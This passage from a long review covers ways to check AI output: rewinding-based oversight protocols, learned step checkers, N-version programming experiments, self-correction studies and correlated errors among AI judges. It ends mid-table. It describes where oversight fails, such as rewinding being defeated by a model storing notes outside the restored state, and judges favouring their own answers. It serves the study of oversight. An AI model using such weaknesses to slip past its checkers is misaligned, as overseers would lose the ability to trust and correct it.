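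Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the cryptographic fingerprint with rewinding, which only the operator of an AI model can do. The checker saves the model's state once the model has worked out its list, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next one. The model has no record of the checker's other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. Unlike the fingerprint, this works even against a model with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues point to recent AI-discovered results claimed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about which problems are hard, and question whether oversight should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions. But rewinding fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker does not restore, such as a file.

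The researchers tested the method with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit at a time and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation collected its verdicts on up to 67 million such views and reported whether most of them were for a given digit. However many views were used, the checker needed only about 76 queries to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. This guarantee covers only the classifier's majority verdict, which could itself be wrong about the digit. The researchers also chose images on which the majority was fairly clear, and they point out that a checker could have estimated it without a producer by sampling a similar number of views. The protocol is meant for computations that do more with the oracle's answers, and it has not been tested on those.

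Both protocols also assume that the checker has a description of the computation but lacks the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that people don't know how to do.

### A checker that learns from an expert

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study tasks where an expert can recognise a correct step but nobody can write down what makes it correct. Their checker learns from the expert's verdicts, then accepts or rejects each step of a producer's reasoning. For example, a producer that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step solution less than once in a million attempts. If a perfect checker filters its steps and allows ten tries at each, it succeeds about 98% of the time.

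A learned checker makes mistakes, but Balcan and colleagues prove that it can still turn a weak producer into a reliable one under certain conditions:

- Some checker of the type being trained agrees with the expert about every step.
- The problem and the preceding steps are enough to judge whether a step is correct.
- On most problems, the producer has at least some minimum chance of finding a correct next step from any correct partial solution it reaches.
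- During training, an expert marks the steps, or the training data contain all the correct solutions to each problem.
- New problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.

The proof also shows that requiring soundness, meaning that the learner never accepts a wrong step, can greatly increase the number of mistakes it makes while learning. Given 1,000 candidate checkers, a learner that may wrongly accept or wrongly reject steps can find the right checker with about ten mistakes. A learner that must be sound may, in the worst case, reject correct steps 999 times. If it could accept one wrong step in that same case, it would make only one mistake in total.

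This guarantee is weaker than Freivalds' because it is an average over the problems and attempts that arise with a particular producer. Balcan and colleagues show that the training method also matters. If a checker learns only from records of an expert reviewing the producer, its own false rejections may later push the producer into attempts that the records hardly cover, where the checker may accept wrong steps more often. Replacing the producer could cause a similar shift in the attempts.

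### Which tasks have a reliable check

Tasks fall into three classes, depending on whether their correctness has an exact definition and how much a check costs.

| Class | High-stakes examples | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact definition, cheap check | Solving the equations for the loads on a bridge; matching kidney donors and patients under fixed compatibility rules; code with a machine-checkable proof | Check every output, whatever produced it |
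| Exact definition, costly check | Showing that flight software or a chip never enters a forbidden state; confirming that a long safety simulation ran as specified | Make the producer supply a proof, or test only some cases |
| No exact definition | Medical advice; a parole decision; a contract's fairness; whether an AI safety study supports its conclusion | Use human judgement, with debate or spot checks to reduce the amount |

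How hard an answer is to check can depend on what the answer is. A hospital can quickly check that a staff rota satisfies every rule, but confirming that no such rota exists may require an enormous search. Interactive proofs make demanding checks easier by shifting work to the producer, but the added work can be large. In Guan and colleagues' largest test, the producer took about 60 times as long as it would have taken to compute the answer directly, partly because looking up the classifier's stored verdicts took almost no time.

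Many high-stakes jobs also combine tasks from different classes. In radiotherapy, a program can recompute the dose that a treatment plan would deliver to each part of the body. But judging whether the tumour is outlined in the right place takes medical expertise, and a correct dose calculation based on a wrong outline would still pass the check.

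## Programs written independently that fail on the same inputs

When a task's answers are hard to check, several parties can do the task separately and compare their answers. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this for software in 1978 and called it *N-version programming*. N teams each write a program from the same specification, without talking to one another. The programs run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on about three inputs in a million.

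Two programs are enough to detect errors, though not to correct them. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Some researchers also wanted to test safety-critical software by running two versions on a very large number of cases and assuming that both were right whenever they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the correct answers. All three uses assume that two programs are rarely wrong on the same inputs.

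### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program, for an imaginary anti-missile system, read up to 100 radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor, based on 15 conditions such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

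Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set of tests, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

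About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so a shared course or teacher is an unlikely explanation.

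Avizienis and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the experiments cited against them had never tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA project that had reached the same result with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one their critics favoured. They concluded only that the programs for this task did not fail independently, so reliability estimates that assume independence may be far too optimistic.

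### Why separate programmers fail together

The students did not copy from one another, so something else must have made their failures coincide. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proposed that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that fail on x. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of a typical program.

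Now pick two programs at random. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. It corresponds to the covariance in the shared-error formula for two checkers.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, each causing half of all programs to fail, and that no program fails on the other 99%. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and a hundred times the rate expected under independence. The second program normally has a 0.5% chance of failing, but if the first has failed, the input must be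 a hard one, so the chance rises to 50%.

Programs can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers worked in complete isolation. Keeping teams apart stops them from passing mistakes to each other, but it doesn't make a hard input any easier to handle.

The model also shows when voting helps. It depends on whether an input defeats a minority or a majority of programs:

| Share of programs that fail on an input | Chance that a majority of 3 fail | Chance that a majority of 9 fail |
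|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |

In the example above, where half of all programs fail on a hard input, a vote among three programs is no more reliable than a single program. If 60% fail on a hard input, adding programs makes the system less reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a more hopeful case, using invented figures they thought reasonable. A typical program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A group of five programs then fails about a hundred times less often than a single program. If their failures were independent, the group would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

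### Choosing methods that fail on different inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when a manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, because an input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. For one program from each method:

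P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method A's programs fail half the time on one 1% of inputs, and method B's fail half the time on a different 1%. Each program fails on 0.5% of inputs, but a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of inputs.

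The result is the main theoretical argument for engineered independence, but it is hard to apply. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that managers seldom know where each method is weak. As with pairs of checkers, a method that differs more from the others may also make too many errors to help. With three programs and a majority vote, three different methods can even do worse than one method used three times.

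There is little evidence of negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that life-critical software requires failure rates so low that no experiment could justify assuming independence.

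### The same task with AI programmers

N-version programming stayed rare partly because writing a program several times costs several times as much. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap, so in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked each model for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

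Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't show that the AI programs were more independent, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincident failures. Among the Rust programs alone, the researchers found 419 coincident failures, compared with about five expected under independence.

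Changing the model, agent system or language did not reliably make programs fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs that had each failed at least once. In 87 of the 158 pairs whose programs came from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are nearly in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

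Even so, voting reduced failures. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted how often a majority failed. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed.

The published figures also show where that improvement came from. The worst program alone contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average, and any two sound partners outvote it. Another 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, mostly on the same inputs. If all 18 shared the same 419 failures, they would contribute 157 to the single-program average. A random group of three has about a 31% chance of including at least two of the 18, so the average group would still have 131 of these shared failures, the number the researchers found. This would suggest that voting removed nearly all of the failures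 unique to individual programs, but only about a sixth of those the programs had in common.

### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

The students' programs show a similar pattern. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that the average single program from the 1986 experiment fails 698 times per million inputs, and the average group of three fails 37 times. This is a 19-fold improvement, but the programs' individual failure rates imply that a group of three would fail only about once per million inputs if the failures were independent. Much of the benefit again came from outvoting the worst program. Without that program, the improvement is 11-fold.

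The software researcher Les Hatton had argued from such results that three ordinary programs are better value than one excellent program, and that this advantage grows as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues doubted the second claim. In the NASA data, the improvement from voting ranged from about twofold to 64-fold across six simulated operating conditions, and it was smallest where the single programs were most reliable. Littlewood's group concluded that nobody can tell in advance whether better programs will make voting more or less worthwhile.

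Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the gain across many more tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, some with ordinary inputs and some with extreme ones.

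A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. On average, 88% of single programs did. A majority vote raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. Nogueira and colleagues divided these gains by the gain that voting would have given if the programs had failed independently. For example, if voting raises reliability from 88% to 91%, but would have raised it to 95% with independent failures, the ratio is three points to seven, or 0.43.

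| How the programs in a group were chosen | Share of possible gain, 3 programs | Share of possible gain, 5 programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference, and changing the prompt made very little. Groups drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat GPT-OSS alone, which was right 98% of the time. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. Someone who already knows which model is best may therefore gain nothing by adding weaker ones to a vote. Voting is more useful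 as protection against a bad program when nobody knows which one it is.

The comparison with independence treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard, so some of the measured correlation comes from differences in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee described this mechanism, but the failures coincide whatever their cause. The failures coincided more on extreme inputs, where a second opinion would be most useful, than on ordinary ones. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. Of the models they did test, the stronger ones failed on more distinctive inputs than the weaker ones, but different programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

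### Shared mistakes and the shared specification

All the programs in each comparison were written from the same specification, so an unclear passage could have led many programmers to misread it in the same way. Knight and Leveson rejected this explanation for the common faults in their experiment. An earlier project had already exposed the ambiguities in their specification, and they judged that none of the common faults came from any ambiguities that remained.

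Ron and colleagues put more blame on the specification, writing that most errors trace back to its weaknesses. Their own fault analysis only partly supports this. It identifies a real ambiguity in two conditions about angles, which a program can calculate in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Some of the Gemini programs failed because of this ambiguity. But the analysis lists the much more common circle fault as an implementation error. The condition, whether three points fit inside a circle, is clear enough, but the programs tested it with the wrong formula.

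Programs failed together even on contest problems, which precisely specify one correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, many programs used a slow step-by-step method instead of a direct calculation, and all ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

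Knight and Leveson also found programs that failed on the same inputs because of seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. So if a reviewer reads two programs and finds no mistake in common, that is weak evidence that they will fail on different inputs.

None of these experiments could detect an error in the specification, because the reference programs followed it too. Shape of Code reports no known published study that has isolated how much a shared specification adds to shared mistakes. Aircraft makers have had to choose a design without such a study. Airbus used differently written programs in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the programs separate would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

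## Experiments on models checking their own answers

Separately written programs fail on the same inputs partly because some inputs are hard for almost everyone. A model checking its own answer faces the same difficulty and also has the tendencies that produced the answer. Early experiments found little benefit from self-checking. *AhaPro* (2026) reports that Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models reconsidering their reasoning without outside feedback may abandon right answers. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), Kaya Stechly and colleagues found in 2024 that models struggled to verify their own reasoning and that revising it often made the results worse. Also in 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that models acting as judges could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them.

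Since then, developers have trained "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering and often correct themselves along the way. AI agents now run their code before submitting it, and some researchers train models specifically to find their own mistakes. Newer experiments also test whether a model can recognise a mistake separately from whether it does so in its own work, a distinction the early experiments mostly did not make.

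### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own reply and lets the model continue from there. The roughly 2,000 tests range from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. The score compares how often the model ends up with the right answer in each version:

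blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open, non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The test requires writing an error into the model's reply, which users can't do with most commercial models. They could with Claude Sonnet 4, and its blind spot was 41.4%.

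Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With this change, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 12% correct answers to 87%, slightly more than in its reasoning mode. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but didn't start doing so on their own.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The examples used to train ordinary chat models are mostly polished answers, and the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. The typical example contains 30 such words in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76.0%, even though almost none of the examples were mathematical and most of the tests were. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

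Every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so the score does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. It also provides little information about reviews in a fresh session, where the model receives its earlier answer in the user's message. Models handle that version better, which may help explain why the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' study wrote more effective tests in a fresh conversation.

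### Wrong answers about medical images

However, a fresh session does not make the checker independent. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh session, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. The researchers then gave each model wrong answers from all six, without naming the source. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the others', with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

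The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a checker accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 4 raises them to 6, so the checker accepts six out of every seven of its own wrong answers, or about 86%. How much difference a given ratio makes depends on where the checker starts:

| Other models' wrong answers accepted | Own wrong answers accepted, odds ratio 2.32 | Own wrong answers accepted, odds ratio 8.53 |
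|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 49% |
| 60% | 78% | 93% |

The study's ratios already allow for the fact that some models are lenient with everyone and some produce more convincing errors.

The model may agree with its own wrong answers because it misreads the image the same way twice, not because it favours its own answers. When the researchers hid the original wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time.

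Jin and colleagues also designed a better check using only the same model. The model first answers the question again and identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the new answer from the original. A fresh session describes that detail without seeing either answer, and another step decides which answer the description supports. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to about 40%, but the study's averages imply that the share of right answers rejected rose from about 16% to 38%. When right and wrong answers are weighted equally, the check's accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, and guessing would give 50%. The models have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to much larger ones.

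### Self-preference with the names hidden

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, looked for self-preference in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7.

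Some models write better answers than others, so comparing how different judges rank the same answer helps separate bias from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, a smaller gap than the average.

Showing the names reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges therefore seem to respond to the text itself, perhaps its style or kind of reasoning. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found that putting a judge's own name on another model's work did not change the judge's scores on average. The evidence that judges favour their own text is more mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to be more lenient towards models from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written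 Text* (2026) reanalysed earlier data and found no detectable preference for a model's own text, as distinct from model-written text in general.

A model can also prefer its own answers without accepting its own errors. Ansari and colleagues' physician review was incomplete, so they had no labels showing which answers were right, and a judge that ranked its own answer higher could sometimes have been correct. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of competing ones, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. With a fixed pass mark, it might reject more of its own answers than another model would.

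### When self-correction raises accuracy

Self-correction can do more good than harm, even without outside feedback on whether an answer is right. Samanta and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In their method, which needs no extra training, the model writes its reasoning one step at a time. If it judges the final answer wrong, it identifies the first faulty step, goes back to the step before and continues from there. This corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

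Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, a model with these rates would correct about 43 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong. If 900 are right, it would correct 11 and make 35 wrong. The break-even point is about 73% accuracy. A stronger model would probably have different rates, but it would also need a more accurate check to benefit.

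The main weakness was deciding which answers to correct. When an oracle made that decision, the same method achieved gains of 15% to 31%, depending on the model. Repeated self-checking also made the models increasingly likely to reject right answers that were still being checked. When Jin and colleagues used the medical models' ordinary checks as feedback for five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

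### Agents that test their own work

Coding agents can check an answer by running code as well as by rereading it. Running code gives an agent evidence from outside the model, although the agent still chooses what to test. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on 89 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, such as repairing an incomplete proof or setting up a database script. The agents almost always checked their work, often by running the program or writing tests for it.

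The researchers recreated each agent's first complete solution and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. They could then compare the agent's first round of checks with the official test results.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong first solutions caught | Solutions that passed the self-check and were right | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 27% |
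| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 78% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 57% |

When a check reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time on average. Passing the check was much weaker evidence that a solution was correct. GPT-5.5's solutions were right 49% of the time before the check, and those that passed were right 64% of the time. Self-checking was still worthwhile because GPT-5.5 repaired three-quarters of the errors it found and kept working after the first check.

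The two stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors than the small Qwen model did, probably because they make fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes Li's similar finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate because stronger models' errors are deeper. The stronger models' lower error rate and lower catch rate nearly cancel out. For both Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.5, about a quarter of all first solutions were wrong and passed the first round of checks.

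This makes it risky to assume that models automatically get better at checking their own answers as they improve overall. But the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Training a model to find its own mistakes

Training can improve self-checking considerably, but it usually requires someone to supply the right answers. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, note that knowing a solution's final answer is wrong does not teach a model where the reasoning failed. Their method uses two copies of one model. The first finds the flaw by comparing the solution with a reference solution. The second learns to write the same kind of review without the reference. After training, the second copy can review solutions to new problems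 without their answers.

The researchers tested this on science problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves. The model got 1.5% right on its own and 2.1% with untrained self-checking. With feedback from the trained checker, it got 21.0%, compared with 8.0% for a Qwen model about 30 times larger. The untrained model could already compare two solutions, and training taught it to use that ability without a reference solution. The outside labels were the reference solutions and the correct final answers.

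Wu and Raghunathan also trained a model on mathematics using its own feedback and no reference solutions. After 20 rounds of checking and revising, it got 39.4% of problems right, compared with 30.4% before this training and 43.3% with the specially trained checker. But the training still relied on outside labels, because it rewarded the model for reaching the correct final answer.

Luo and colleagues' training method also depends on labels. A smaller model writes a first solution, and a stronger one then shows how to check and repair it. The researchers kept only the demonstrations that passed the official tests. Training on these demonstrations raised the final accuracy of three Qwen models by about 10 to 17 percentage points.

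Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, did without labels. They used logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the task is to work out who is who. Google's Gemma 3 models wrote several solutions to each puzzle, judged each one repeatedly, and then learned to prefer the solutions they had judged correct. The researchers compared this with training on true verdicts:

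- The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4% in a simple version of the method.
- The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 31.0% to 44.8% with the best version, compared with 53.3% after training on true verdicts.
- The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% when it also revised its solutions in response to its own feedback, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with true verdicts.

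The last result is the best evidence that a model can sometimes use its own judgments in place of outside labels. However, the puzzles suit self-checking because a model can test a proposed solution by checking each statement in turn. On broader reasoning benchmarks, the gains were modest and accuracy sometimes fell. The models had also already had general instruction training, which typically relies on human feedback or known answers.

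Trained self-verifiers can reduce the need for a person at the time of the check, but most still depend on verdicts someone gave earlier on similar tasks. If no one can reliably say which answers are right, as with many judgements about medical care or AI safety research, developers cannot use these training methods in the same way.

### When the model lacks the knowledge

A prompt such as "Wait" only helps if the model can recognise the mistake. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a change of presentation could remove only that share. The models missed the rest both in their own output and in a user's message, although better prompting or more reasoning might have exposed some of them. The 64.5% blind spot is much larger because it leaves out mistakes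 that the models couldn't correct in either place.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied the *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a model can check an answer and how well it can produce one. They trained eight open models on sentences containing invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, they also remained better at checking the original facts than at producing them.

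A model in this intermediate state might give the wrong cure, then reject it when asked to check. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because the researchers mainly tested checking on wrong answers they had supplied. A model may find its own wrong answers more plausible than those.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models about stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, expecting the training data to cover the prices best and the lottery worst. For recent, widely reported events, the models could give the answer and check it. With less coverage, they could check a proposed answer but not produce it. With too little coverage, they could do neither, and asking the same model again would not help because it had never learned the number.

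Outdated knowledge causes a different problem. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions when checking. If a drug's recommended dose changed, such a model could give the new dose and still approve a prescription for the old one.

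## Experiments on using different models as checkers

A model that accepts its own mistakes may still catch another model's. Jin and colleagues found some support for this. Each of their medical models accepted more of its own wrong answers than of the others'. The most common way to make checking independent is therefore to use another company's model as the checker, or to have several models vote.

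### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, every question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60% of the time on average. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

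Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds about two percentage points. Company names can also be a poor guide to which models share errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions and gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of them, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

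This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two very accurate models may share fewer errors in total than two less accurate ones, even if they give the same answer in a larger proportion of the cases where both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

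similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

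The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose steadily with accuracy on both sets of questions.

Both studies found that this overlap distorts the verdicts of AI judges. Kim and colleagues showed that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrates more accurate models, because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

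### What a panel of judges is worth

If one extra judge is not independent enough, a team might add several. The formula for effective votes, n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r), shows how much this helps. If every judge's errors have the same variance, averaging k judges with error correlation r reduces that variance as much as averaging n independent judges, which divides it by n. As k grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

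Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges is worth more than about 2.6:

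| Number of judges | Effective votes at r = 0.391 | Effective votes at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. Rewording the prompt or reordering the answers hardly changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. Among other ways of combining the votes, the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

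Effective votes describe an average, but if a single objection is enough to send work back, the important figure is how often all the judges are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this rate for 67 leading models. The rate was close to zero on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because at least one of 67 models will usually guess right. It was higher on open-ended mathematics and code, where estimates from pairwise correlations were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. A single-objection rule also produces more false alarms as judges are added.

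### Larger panels and newer models

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They used three tasks that Kohli had also used, and the whole panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Working backwards through the formula gives the mean correlations:

| Task | Kohli's nine judges | Li and colleagues' 32 judges |
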